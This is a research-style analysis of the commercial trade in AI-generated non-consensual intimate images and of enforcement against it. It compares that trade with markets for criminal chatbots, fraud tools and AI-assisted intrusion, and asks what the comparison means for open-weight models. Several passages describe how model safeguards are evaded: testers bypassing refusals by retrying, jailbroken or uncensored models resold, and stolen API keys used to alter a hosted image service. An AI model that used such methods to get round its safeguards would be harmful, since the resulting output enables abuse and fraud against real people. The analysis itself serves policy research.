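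A forum can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to the vote, so simply comparing posts before and after it would mislead. The researchers instead built a synthetic control, which uses other categories on the same forum to estimate what a category would have looked like without the vote. Suppose a deepfake section receives 100 posts a week, while two ordinary pornographic sections receive 80 and 140. Two-thirds of 80 plus one-third of 140 is also 100. If the ordinary sections later receive 90 and 150, the same weights predict 110 posts for the deepfake section. If it receives 160, that is 50 more than predicted.

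The prediction for week *t* is *w*₁*Y*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*Y*₂(*t*) + …, where each *Y* is the number of posts in an ordinary section and the weights *w* are positive or zero and add up to one. The software picks the weights that best reproduce the deepfake section's whole history before the event.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as though the event had targeted it. For every section, they divided the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio of the 27, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 27.

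| What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference from the prediction | Rank of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, posts on the adult requests board | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, posts in the deepfake section | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, newly active contributors to that section | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, posts labelled "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, newly active contributors of such posts | +11 | 1st of 56 |
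| Website B, posts labelled "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, posts labelled "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Five of the seven series rose above the prediction, and the other two did not change significantly. The 4chan result is statistically the weakest of the five because, with only ten boards to compare, even a first-place ranking has a 10% probability of arising by chance. The board is still a good measure of demand, since 86.1% of 1,000 hand-labelled opening posts asked for synthetic NCII. Over 23 weeks, Website A had about 17,000 more posts than predicted, which is more than a fifth of all posts in its deepfake section during the study.

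Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity from one platform to another. Given the post counts, I doubt that this is the main explanation. Between its launch in 2018 and late 2023, MrDeepFakes accumulated 48,734 posts with media, or about 160 a week. Website A alone gained more than four times as many. Unless MrDeepFakes had grown enormously in its last 18 months, or its members posted far more after moving, most of the increase must have come from somewhere else.

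Better tools are one possible explanation for the rise. Comparison with the ordinary sections can correct for a change that affects all pornography on a forum, such as a holiday, but not for one that affects only AI-made material. Alibaba released Wan 2.1 in late February 2025, and Website A's deepfake section began to exceed its predicted activity in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. The researchers considered other reasons for the early rise, including users anticipating the Act and a British deadline of 16 March for websites to assess their risk of illegal content. When they moved the start of the event back to that date, the average gap between actual and predicted posts on Website A hardly changed, at 763 a week. This confirms that activity rose but does not identify the cause.

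A site-wide outage from 14 to 25 April complicates the 4chan case, because the vote came three days after the site returned.

The study is therefore good evidence that the Act's passage and the closure did not suppress sharing on these forums, but weak evidence of how much sharing they displaced. MrDeepFakes also had a marketplace for commissioned videos and years of technical advice, and a count of posts elsewhere can't show whether the people who sold videos or gave advice there moved to other sites. The study also did not count visits or sales at nudify services, whose customers may never post anything.

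Timing also limits the study. The Act's criminal provisions took effect in May 2025, but platforms did not have to remove reported images within 48 hours until 19 May 2026, almost eight months after the data end. The researchers saw no sign that any of the three sites was taking such images down. Website A appeared to ignore removal requests altogether. Website B generally seemed to comply, and two of the three categories did not rise there. That might mean legal pressure works better on sites that want to look respectable, although users may have stopped applying the labels "Fakes" and "Celebrities".

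Bans have displaced this community before. MrDeepFakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also point to the closure of two large sites for sex advertisements after the United States passed laws against sex trafficking that year. Within months, advertisements and visitors had increased at foreign sites beyond the reach of American law.

Participants in the 4chan discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied knew about the new law but mostly dismissed it. When one asked in October 2025 whether anyone had been arrested for posting, another said no and added that people were still posting celebrity deepfakes every day. Members who did worry moved their more extreme images to private groups, where researchers can't observe them.

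In September 2026, Cole reports, the first man convicted under the Act received 15 years in prison. His case is a poor guide to what an ordinary user risks, because he also threatened numerous victims and his devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI. Publishing a fake nude of an adult carries at most two years. His sentence may still frighten people who read only the headline, but it is too recent for anyone to have measured the effect.

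### Civitai's ban on real people

Civitai, the largest site for sharing image models, tightened its rules in April 2025. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, it did so because it expected closer scrutiny. In May it banned models of real people, and on 23 May it paused card payments because its processor had withdrawn. The site turned to cryptocurrency and stayed open. A year later it was still one of the two main sources of the listings that Wang and colleagues counted.

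Losing card payments would hurt a nudify service more than it hurt Civitai. The processor's withdrawal threatened Civitai's income but didn't reduce the supply of files, because most of what Civitai distributes is free to download.

The ban on likenesses removed files, and there is some evidence that it made celebrity LoRAs harder to find. One 4chan user complained in July 2025 that members now had to make new ones privately, and that he couldn't find any for two of the women he wanted. But copies of many models already existed elsewhere. The guides on 4chan directed users to torrents of celebrity LoRAs, which let them download files from one another without a central site. *From Celebrities to Anyone* still found working links to sexual models of specific people in early 2026.

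Medeiros and colleagues also measured how often 4chan posts mentioned resources such as models, LoRAs and file-sharing services. Mentions rose briefly in July and August 2025, and they suggest that Civitai's ban may have pushed the exchange of these files onto 4chan. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so there is no earlier level to compare with. The rise also came two months after the ban and then faded, whereas people who had lost their usual source would have needed a permanent replacement immediately. Alibaba's release of another version of Wan at the end of July could equally explain the rise, since it gave users plenty of new files to discuss.

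The ban probably made likeness models harder to find for people who had relied on Civitai's search page, but did little to stop those who knew where else to look. A model-sharing site can achieve more by checking uploads than by removing files later, when people may already have copied them.

### Promotion and app stores

The sharpest recorded fall was in Reddit mentions of a nudify app, and it followed the app's own decision to cut back its referral credits. Medeiros and colleagues counted posts rather than purchases, so it is unknown whether the app also lost customers.

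App stores are a promising place to intervene because Apple and Google control the listings, search results and payments. In March 2026, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched both stores using the usual terms for nudify apps and readily found some. The same searches in June returned none. Between the two searches, the Tech Transparency Project published its second investigation, and EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined about 55 other organisations in asking state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google.

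Apps can remain on sale even when a search for them returns nothing. In mid-July David Chiu, San Francisco's City Attorney, wrote to Apple and Google about 13 apps that were still on sale, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. According to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026), their developers advertised them mainly as face-swap tools, but investigators could use them to put a person's face on an explicit picture or to generate a fake nude. Google told reporters that it had suspended hundreds of apps and restricted search terms such as "nudify". That restriction alone could have emptied the institute's search results in June, even if apps remained in the store under more innocent descriptions.

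Chiu accused the companies of aiding and abetting the sale of illegal pornography by hosting the apps, processing payments and keeping a share. He gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply and threatened penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. He also asked them to stop processing payments for the developers and to check regularly for replacement apps. Google removed all five apps on his list. Apple removed three, began closing their developers' accounts, and told the developers of four others to fix violations or have their apps removed.

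These measures have probably reduced casual discovery, since a teenager who searches an app store for "nudify" now finds fewer apps than in March. Their effect on use is unknown. Estimates of downloads and revenue before and after June would help measure it, especially if they included face-swap apps, which customers and developers would probably turn to instead.

### Seizures and lawsuits

Prosecutors' most visible successes in 2026 were against sites that publish finished images. A nudify service instead makes a new image for each customer, often in private, and may publish nothing. The two kinds of business break different laws, and losing a web address affects them differently.

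| Action | Target | What the target did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco lawsuit, August 2024 | 16 websites at first | Made images | 11 shut down, at least in California, by February 2026 |
| US Justice Department, June 2026 | Two web addresses | Published images | Both seized, and one man arrested in France |
| San Francisco letters, July 2026 | 13 apps | Made images | Eight removed, four developers warned |
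| Manhattan District Attorney, September 2026 | 12 web addresses | Published and sold images and videos | All seized, with nobody charged when the office announced it |

The June case was the first seizure of a web address under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Italian police alerted American investigators to a site called CFake, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. The Americans then shared evidence with France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, and French police made an arrest in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. French investigators found that the site had about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, along with 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

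In September Manhattan prosecutors seized 12 more web addresses under a court order. The sites sold deepfake videos of about 1,200 people, most of them women in public life, and let other makers sell theirs (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The case began with a complaint from a woman who had found images of herself. Under the state law used in the case, the offence can be a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in jail (Lane, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, 2026). District Attorney Alvin Bragg acknowledged that many more sites were operating.

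Between February and March 2026, Morgan, Farid and Nightingale checked 400 candidate addresses and identified 88 sites that hosted nonconsensual AI-made intimate images, 38 of which were dedicated to them, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). Twelve seizures would be a substantial share of those 38 if the seized sites were among them, but nobody has reported whether they were.

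Such a seizure helps the people depicted, even if it reduces nothing else, because it cuts off a large public collection at once and search engines stop sending strangers to it. The operator may keep a copy and reopen under another name, so the arrest in the French part of the June case makes that result more likely to last than a seizure alone would. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office has promised to watch for new addresses. But neither operation affected the tools that make the images, and a customer who wants a fake nude of a classmate would not have found one on a celebrity site.

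San Francisco's lawsuit is the better test for nudify services. The sites it named received more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024). San Francisco City Attorney Chiu announced in June 2025 that ten sites had closed. By February 2026 the total was 11, according to his interview with Mantzarlis in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026). Some of these sites may be closed only to Californians, which would leave their operators free to serve everyone else.

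Traffic to the leading sites is a rough measure of the trade, and it is unclear whether it rose or fell after the lawsuit because the three counts cover different sites. The 16 sites averaged about 33 million visits a month in early 2024, while the ten largest sites on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list averaged 54 million between December 2025 and February 2026. Those figures suggest that other sites more than replaced the traffic the closed ones lost. Indicator's count of just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025 suggests a decline instead. The counts also can't be used to estimate how large the trade would have become had San Francisco not sued.

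### What made earlier measures last

Researchers have studied enforcement against other online trades for much longer. Two of these closely resemble the nudify trade: selling medicines through spam email and selling denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. In both, many small sellers advertised openly, charged ordinary consumers modest sums and could replace a lost web address within hours.

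Levchenko and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), followed spam from the email to the sale, bought some of the goods and identified the bank behind each payment. In their data, three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the medicines, counterfeit goods and software that spammers advertised. Web addresses and hosting were cheap and plentiful by comparison. A seller who lost a bank needed days or weeks to find another, had to pay to set up the account, and had few banks to choose from.

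*Priceless* (McCoy and colleagues, 2012) documents what happened when the owners of the copied brands acted on this weakness. The owners' investigators placed test orders, used the card transactions to identify the banks receiving the money, and complained to Visa or Mastercard. The card networks could penalise the bank, so the bank had a reason to drop the seller. Where brand owners kept complaining, sellers lost account after account, and some gave up. Others began screening customers to keep out investigators, which also turned away genuine buyers.

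Seizing web addresses did less lasting damage to the denial-of-service trade. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and colleagues, 2025) studied an international operation that began in December 2022. More than half the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but with 80% to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but for no more than about six weeks. After a second wave, every seized site returned and the number of attacks barely changed.

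Nudify services get most of their traffic from people who know the address or find it through a search engine, so a seizure should deprive an individual service of many visitors. Those visitors then find another service, so the trade as a whole recovers unless the police act against many services at once, and again when replacements appear.

Advertising seems to have deterred people from buying denial-of-service attacks. British police paid for search advertisements warning young people who looked for such attacks that buying one was a crime. Collier and colleagues found in 2019 that attacks in Britain stopped growing during the campaign but kept rising in the United States. Many users of nudify tools are also teenagers who may not know the law and who start with a search engine, but nobody appears to have tested similar advertisements on them.

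Where measures lasted, they deprived sellers of something expensive to replace, and customers had no convenient alternative. The company that had supplied the sellers stood to lose money if it did nothing, and someone kept checking, month after month, whether the sellers had come back.

Card payments meet the first of these conditions less well than they did in 2011. The spam pharmacies' customers had few ways to pay other than by card, whereas a nudify service can take cryptocurrency or Telegram's Stars. But some services offer discounts for paying in cryptocurrency, which suggests that many customers would rather use a card. Services that accept cards through an intermediary also depend on its access to the card networks. No study has published a count of these intermediaries, but if a few serve most of the trade, they are in much the same position as the three banks were.

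The nudify trade also lacks a persistent complainant. Drug and software companies had trademarks to protect and money to spend on investigators, while the people in the pictures rarely know which service made them. Public officials could take on the role. The state attorneys general who wrote to payment companies in August 2025 also sent a separate letter to search engines (Alaska Department of Law, *Attorney General Treg Taylor Joins Bipartisan Coalition*, 2025). A letter asking companies to do more is much weaker than a test purchase that identifies a particular account. Investigators could easily make such purchases without harming anyone, because services sell credits in advance and an investigator can trace the payment without uploading a photograph.

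## Whether other markets for AI misuse have grown the same way

Among criminals who sell AI tools for hacking and fraud and whose models researchers have identified, most used closed models. Some sellers have built on free open-weight models, as the nudify business did. No study has found a seller of these tools with an audience like that of a leading nudify site.

### Criminal chatbots in 2023

A criminal chatbot is a service that, according to its seller, will write things ordinary chatbots refuse to, such as malicious software, deceptive emails and fake login pages. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) compiled the first systematic record of this trade. They searched 13,353 listings posted on nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 14 such services from 11 sellers. The first appeared in April 2023. In July and August the number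 of listings rose from two to 12.

Most sellers charged by subscription, and prices ranged from 78 cents for 50 messages to $199 a month. For comparison, a conventional piece of malicious software on the same kind of market cost $399.

The researchers obtained working copies of nine services and identified the model behind seven. Six used models from OpenAI, and one used a variant of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The paper labels five of the seven "uncensored", but the label does not mean open-weight, since most of those five ran on OpenAI's models, including older ones with fewer safeguards.

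WormGPT was the best-known service, and the team found two cryptocurrency addresses that its seller used only for sales. Customers sent $28,325 to them between 20 July and 12 September 2023, or about $16,000 a month. Indicator's estimate for 18 nudify sites works out to an average of $24,000 to $170,000 a month each. WormGPT's income came in 84 payments, but 57 of them averaged only $27, and a month's access cost €109, so it probably had fewer than 84 paying customers.

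Free alternatives seem to have been much more popular. Lin and colleagues found 198 free chatbots for the same purposes on Poe and FlowGPT, public websites where users can build bots on existing models. The 73 on FlowGPT had been used about 770,000 times in total, or about 10,600 times each on average, though many of those users may only have been curious. All but two of the 198 ran on closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Someone who wants a free fake nude usually has to ask a volunteer and wait, whereas these bots answered at once, so people had much less reason to pay for a similar service.

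The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised to email access automatically, but never received it. Forum users said the sellers of two other services had cheated them, bringing the total to five suspected scams among 14 services. That number is uncertain because some sellers suspected the researchers of being investigators, and one refused to deal with them for that reason.

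The working services were not very good either, and the more expensive ones were not reliably better. Evil-GPT, which cost $10, produced code that at least compiled in 57% of its answers, compared with 22% for BadGPT at $120 a month. When the team asked the nine services for programs to exploit two known software flaws, none of the 50 results worked. The team also showed emails to 83 people, who recognised 78% of the chatbots' deceptive emails as fraudulent but only 69% of those written by humans. These results date from 2023, and current models are far more capable.

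By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked. Three had stopped because on 4 January OpenAI retired the old models they relied on, though it was not pursuing criminals. Stability AI could not similarly disable a nudify service that runs Stable Diffusion. Of the 25 original listings, 24 were still online, so counting advertisements would have greatly overstated how many services survived.

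### Criminal chatbots in 2025 and 2026

Google judged in November 2025 that the underground market for AI tools had matured that year. According to the security company Rapid7 (2026), sellers now offer subscriptions, private customer support and delivery through Telegram, much like ordinary software businesses, but their services are far less stable.

Prices seem to have fallen, although nobody has tracked the same products over time. Digital Watch's *Underground AI tools marketed for hacking raise alarms among cybersecurity experts* reports that WormGPT 4 appeared in September 2025 with lifetime access from about $220, roughly what two months of the original had cost. A seller who expects to shut down within a year loses little by offering lifetime access. Antipov's *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (August 2026) describes an $8 subscription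 to an uncensored model. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) puts the usual subscription price in December at $20 to $50.

Customers may still not get what they pay for. A toolkit called Xanthorox was advertised as a custom AI that ran on the seller's computers, which would have kept customers' requests away from any AI company. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found in February that it actually ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Google then disabled the accounts it could identify.

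Ведомости's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) describes a similar deception, in which dark web sellers pass off ordinary models as special hacking AI. Experts the Russian newspaper consulted said customers were overpaying for models with normal safeguards. No recent study has counted how many products are scams, so the five suspected cases among 14 services in 2023 are still the closest thing to a rate. A count today would need to separate sellers who deliver nothing from those who deliver an ordinary chatbot under a frightening name.

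Open-weight models have become more common in this trade, but their share is unknown. Cato Networks, a security company, examined two Telegram bots sold under the WormGPT name in 2025 and found that one ran on Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model. Rapid7 lists altered open-weight models as one of several common foundations for these tools, along with repackaged commercial services. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found another subscription service in September, sold as an alternative to tricking ChatGPT or Claude into ignoring their safeguards.

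Sellers have plenty of open-weight models to choose from. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 language models on Hugging Face that lacked effective safeguards, and confirmed this for all 84 they tested. Users had downloaded 25 of the models more than a million times each. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B, a general-purpose base model that its developer had released without a content filter. Downloads are a poor measure of misuse, because most people who download such a model presumably want it for ordinary work.

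The same team searched for businesses built on these models and found 52 web applications in seven public directories of AI tools, but just 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums. The web applications included hacking assistants and many services for erotic role-play and storytelling. One of these services reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If only one in ten paid, the service would earn about $28,000 a month, almost as much as WormGPT's total recorded revenue. This suggests that open-weight language models support a sizeable consumer business when the product is sexual. It is not evidence of a larger criminal market, because erotic role-play is often legal.

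Experienced forum members also teach newcomers to build their own substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, and share the software they need. This free help competes with those chatbots, just as the guides on 4chan compete with nudify services. A buyer who can use malicious code is more likely to be able to build a substitute than a typical nudify customer, so free instructions probably take more business from criminal chatbots than from nudify services.

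### Face-swapping and voice cloning for fraud

Scammers buy AI tools that help them pose as somebody else. Face-swap tools can replace the caller's face during a live video call, and voice-cloning tools imitate a particular person's voice. Romance scammers use these tools to support an invented identity, while other scammers pretend to be a victim's relative or employer.

Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum advertisements for voice bots that make fraudulent phone calls, and a service that creates attractive fake people, with photographs and messages, for romance scams. Some had positive reviews, which Sophos did not verify. The company believes that only a limited number of criminals currently use generative AI in their fraud. ReliaQuest, another security company, found specialists who sell their labour, building deepfake software and AI call centres to order. Their business is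 more like the commissions on MrDeepFakes than a nudify website.

Advertised prices are low. In 2025 the security company Kaspersky reported offers of real-time fake video from $50 and fake voices from $30. These starting prices don't show what a scam operation pays for a tool that works throughout a long call. A scammer can also afford much more than a nudify customer, because one successful deception may bring in thousands of dollars.

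A scammer who wants a cloned voice may not need an illicit seller. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, tested six mainstream voice-cloning products in 2025. Four had no technical check that the speaker had agreed, and a clone cost at most a few dollars. Like the makers of photo editors without safeguards, those companies sell a lawful product that some customers misuse.

The best-known marketplace for scammers' supplies was Huione Guarantee, a collection of Telegram channels that mainly served criminal groups in Southeast Asia. Its merchants offered money laundering, stolen personal data and face-changing software. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that the marketplace had handled about $27 billion by the time Telegram banned it in May 2025. Most of that money had nothing to do with AI. Chainalysis, another such firm, reported that AI vendors' revenue on Huione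 grew about twentyfold between 2021 and 2024, probably from a small base.

The word "guarantee" meant that the marketplace held a buyer's payment until the merchant delivered. This made buying from a stranger safer and gave merchants a reason to care about their reputation.

After Telegram's ban, many merchants moved to a rival marketplace called Tudou Guarantee, also on Telegram. The move shows how quickly these sellers can switch marketplaces, but not how well the AI vendors among them survived. No study has measured how long a typical face-swap or voice-cloning seller stays in business.

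It is also unclear which models these sellers use. They could build on open software, since the developer of DeepFaceLab, the free face-swap program, has also published a program for live video. Fraudsters use closed models as well. Anthropic (2026) listed scams and fraud among the kinds of misuse of its Claude models that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those cases mainly involve a language model, which can write a scammer's messages but cannot change a face on video.

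### What intruders use

Most of the detailed evidence on AI-assisted computer intrusion involves closed models. In its February report, Google said that attackers had trouble developing their own models and relied on mature ones such as Gemini. By May, it saw criminals and state-backed groups using commercial models on a large scale. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes some groups that registered accounts in bulk, exploited free trials and pooled accounts so that a ban on one would have little effect.

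The May report also describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes a criminal group developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The group planned to use the exploit against many targets, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack by alerting the maker. Google has high confidence that the group used an AI model, and does not think it was Gemini. It did not identify the model, so the case is not evidence for either side of the argument about open weights.

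Open-weight models do appear in some cases. In November 2025, Google reported that malicious software used by Russian state hackers sent requests to a model through Hugging Face. Models there generally have open weights, but the hackers still depended on a mainstream company to run one. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google's findings from September 2026 cover attackers who use commercial models and others who use open-weight ones.

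Flashpoint, a company that sells intelligence about criminal forums, describes a much larger role for open and altered models. It says that in the first half of 2026 criminals moved to tools they run on their own computers, and no longer need to buy access or ask for help on forums. If so, the visible market may shrink even as criminals use these tools more.

Both accounts may be accurate because the companies observe different things. Google can examine requests to Gemini, and Anthropic requests to Claude, but neither can see a model running on a criminal's own machine, so their evidence makes closed models look more dominant than they are. Flashpoint follows what criminals discuss and sell, but a tool's presence on a forum doesn't show that anyone has used it successfully. A fair estimate of open models' share of misuse would require a study of attackers' seized computers, and none has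 appeared.

People sell AI services for intrusion, and much of what they sell is access to someone else's closed model. Sophos found sellers of shared accounts and API keys, the codes that let software use a model and bill the key's owner. Two of the sellers attracted interest quickly even though they were new to the forums. ReliaQuest also describes a trade in discounted premium accounts.

*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises Google's September findings, including that average marketplace prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled during 2026. Demand from attackers may have risen, or providers may have reduced the supply by getting better at closing accounts. Stolen accounts are scarce, unlike downloaded models, because two buyers who share an account use up the same allowance and the provider can close it for both of them.

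Some attackers also steal computing power. In one case that Google investigated, an intruder used a stolen access code to enter a company's cloud account, switched on AI services and requested more graphics hardware. The company would have received the bill. In another case, attackers took under six hours to plan, build and run a campaign to steal passwords, using a compromised cloud system and an AI coding chatbot. These attackers already had access to a victim's system, so the case doesn't show that a beginner could buy the same result.

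A few sellers offer software that buyers run themselves. Trellix, a security company, examined advertisements for a hacking tool called APEX AI and noted that no AI provider can ban the tool's users or see what they do. Customers could also keep using it if the seller disappeared. This removes the weakness that ended three of the chatbots in 2024, but it also makes it hard for the seller to stop customers from copying the product. Trellix could not verify from outside whether the tool did what its seller claimed.

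Stolen access has also supported a trade in sexual images. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using its customers' stolen API keys to get into its AI image service, alter the service's capabilities and resell access. Buyers used it to make non-consensual intimate images of celebrities, among other things. An illicit image service can therefore run on a closed model, but this one needed a supply of stolen keys, and Microsoft could trace the activity, cut off access and name four alleged members of the group in court.

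### Why the trades differ

Closed models are more useful to hackers and scammers than to nudify operators, partly because many hacking and scam requests look harmless. A request to undress a woman in a photograph reveals its purpose, but a request for a polite email or a short program usually doesn't. Google says that one malware family's requests to Gemini would probably not have seemed malicious without context. A provider that blocked every such request would also block its ordinary customers.

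Criminals also have a stronger reason to pay for the best model. Older open-weight models can already produce the convincing picture a nudify customer needs, but an intruder competes with defenders who keep improving, so a somewhat better model can decide whether an attack succeeds. In the 2023 tests, 21% of answers from the service that ran on Llama 2 contained code that compiled, compared with 67% for the best service using OpenAI's models. Another service using an OpenAI model reached only 5%, so the seller's work also mattered.

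The buyers also differ. Someone who buys a criminal chatbot gets only text or code and, unlike a nudify customer, still has to find a victim, use the result and collect the money without getting caught. Far fewer people can do this than can use a nudify app, which requires only a photograph and a phone, and many of those who can don't need a reseller.

A nudify customer can also judge the picture immediately, whereas a novice hacker may not know whether a program works until it fails. Herley and Florêncio argued in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009) that buyers in a criminal market won't pay much for a good product if they can't recognise one, so people with something valuable prefer to use it themselves, and the cheats remain. Forums try to limit the problem with reviews and arbitration. Sophos found complaints against one seller of an AI hacking tool in several forums' arbitration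 sections, all apparently resolved.

Like nudify services, most of these sellers depend on mainstream companies, though for different things. Sellers of criminal chatbots can reach their smaller audience on forums and Telegram, but those who resell closed models need an AI provider to generate every answer.

The table compares the trades. "Unknown" means that no study has produced a usable estimate.

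| | Nudify services | Criminal chatbots | Fraud tools | AI access and tools for intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of demand | Tens of millions of visitors a month | Unknown now; probably fewer than 84 paying customers for the best-known service in two months of 2023 | Unknown; some buyers are large scam operations | Unknown; average prices of stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026 |
| Skill needed | None | Little to get an answer, more to use it | Little to clone a voice, more to run a scam | Considerable for most attacks, though AI is reducing it |
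| Ease of checking the product | Easy: the customer sees a picture, often free | Hard for a novice; five of 14 services in 2023 were suspected scams | Fairly easy: the buyer can watch or listen | Easy for an account, which may soon stop working; hard for a hacking tool |
| Share of open models | Probably most, by inference | One of seven identified in 2023; mixed since, share unknown | Unknown | Both in use, share unknown; most documented cases involve closed models |
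| Reliance on mainstream platforms | High: search, social media, app stores, Telegram and web hosting | High for those that resell closed models; otherwise mainly Telegram | High: Telegram and lawful voice-cloning products | High for stolen accounts and cloud computing; low for tools that buyers run themselves |

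## What nudify services predict about more capable open models

Newer open-weight models can write software, imitate voices and answer questions about biology. If the nudify trade is a guide, people will sell the harmful uses of those abilities too. The reasoning has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication.
2. Users can remove a model's safeguards cheaply.
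3. Some people want the harmful output and will pay for it.
4. Hosted services let them buy it without any skill.
5. Intermediaries and the law act slowly.
6. A market will therefore form around each harmful capability that becomes available in an open-weight model.

Kamachee and colleagues defend much of this for synthetic NCII. In their account, a few capable image models came out in 2022 with open weights and weak safeguards, and model-sharing sites spread sexual variants of them. The same thing began to happen with video models in 2025. They do not extend the argument to hacking or weapons, and they stress that open-weight models also support safety research and help prevent a concentration of power. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* adds that when a website removes deepfake software, replacements can appear just as quickly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models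 on Cyber?* (July 2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, accepts that the claims about weights and safeguards also hold for hacking.

The pattern recurred in video, which is good evidence that the trade adopts better open models as they appear. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of misuse, because people who sell fake videos already had customers, websites and ways to get paid from selling fake pictures. Criminal chatbots are a harder test, since both the product and the buyers were new. A market formed for them too, but most of the services that researchers could trace to a model ran on closed models, and the best-known had few customers.

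### Permanent weights

Removing copies of a published model is slow even on the main websites. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

How long a published model stays dangerous depends on how fast its targets can change. A hacking tool from 2023 is of little use today, partly because software makers have fixed many of the flaws it could exploit. Fake nudes only have to convince a human viewer, so a model that could make convincing ones in 2023 still can. Age reduces the danger least in biology, because the human body can't be updated the way software can.

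### Removable safeguards

AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its hacking tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, refused some tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. In July, AISI and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

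A developer can instead try to leave the dangerous knowledge out, as Moonshot did with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity material from the training data and practice tasks but kept general coding skills. It published the weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model did about as well as one of Anthropic's strongest models from June at breaking into three simulated networks.

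The filtering may still have made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, but there is no unfiltered version to compare it with. Hacking is also unusually hard to filter out, because a good programmer already has much of the necessary skill. Specialised knowledge of dangerous pathogens overlaps less with what ordinary users need, so a developer could probably remove more of it without ruining the product.

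Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This marginal-risk test limits an open model only relative to the best closed ones. As closed models improve, it permits the release of ever more capable hacking tools.

### Enough buyers, and a product they can check

Demand for fake nudes is unusually large, which is the main reason to doubt that other capabilities will produce a similar trade. A simple condition shows why size matters. Suppose *N* people see a seller's offer each month, a share *s* of them buy, and each purchase leaves the seller *m* dollars after direct costs. The business survives only if

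*N* × *s* × *m* > *F*,

where *F* is the monthly cost of staff, web addresses and everything else that doesn't depend on sales.

If a nudify site gets a million visitors a month, 1% of them buy, and it keeps $7 per buyer after variable costs, it has $70,000 a month to cover its fixed costs. If a criminal chatbot's advertisement reaches 5,000 forum members a month, 1% of them buy, and it keeps $70 per buyer, it has $3,500. With fixed costs of $10,000 a month, the chatbot would fail despite earning ten times as much per customer. It would need $1,400 from each buyer to match the nudify site.

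The share of potential buyers who go on to buy depends partly on whether they can tell that the product works, which is much easier with a picture than with a hacking program. Sellers can reassure buyers by letting a marketplace hold the payment until delivery, or by charging only for results. Neither arrangement helps much if the buyer cannot check the result without committing a serious crime.

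Demand also depends on free and lawful alternatives, which already compete with sellers of criminal chatbots and cloned voices. People will therefore pay for some harmful capabilities but not others, and the release of the weights does not determine which.

### One step or many

Making a fake nude takes one step, but breaking into a company takes a long series of steps, and a hosted service that only runs the model leaves most of them to the customer.

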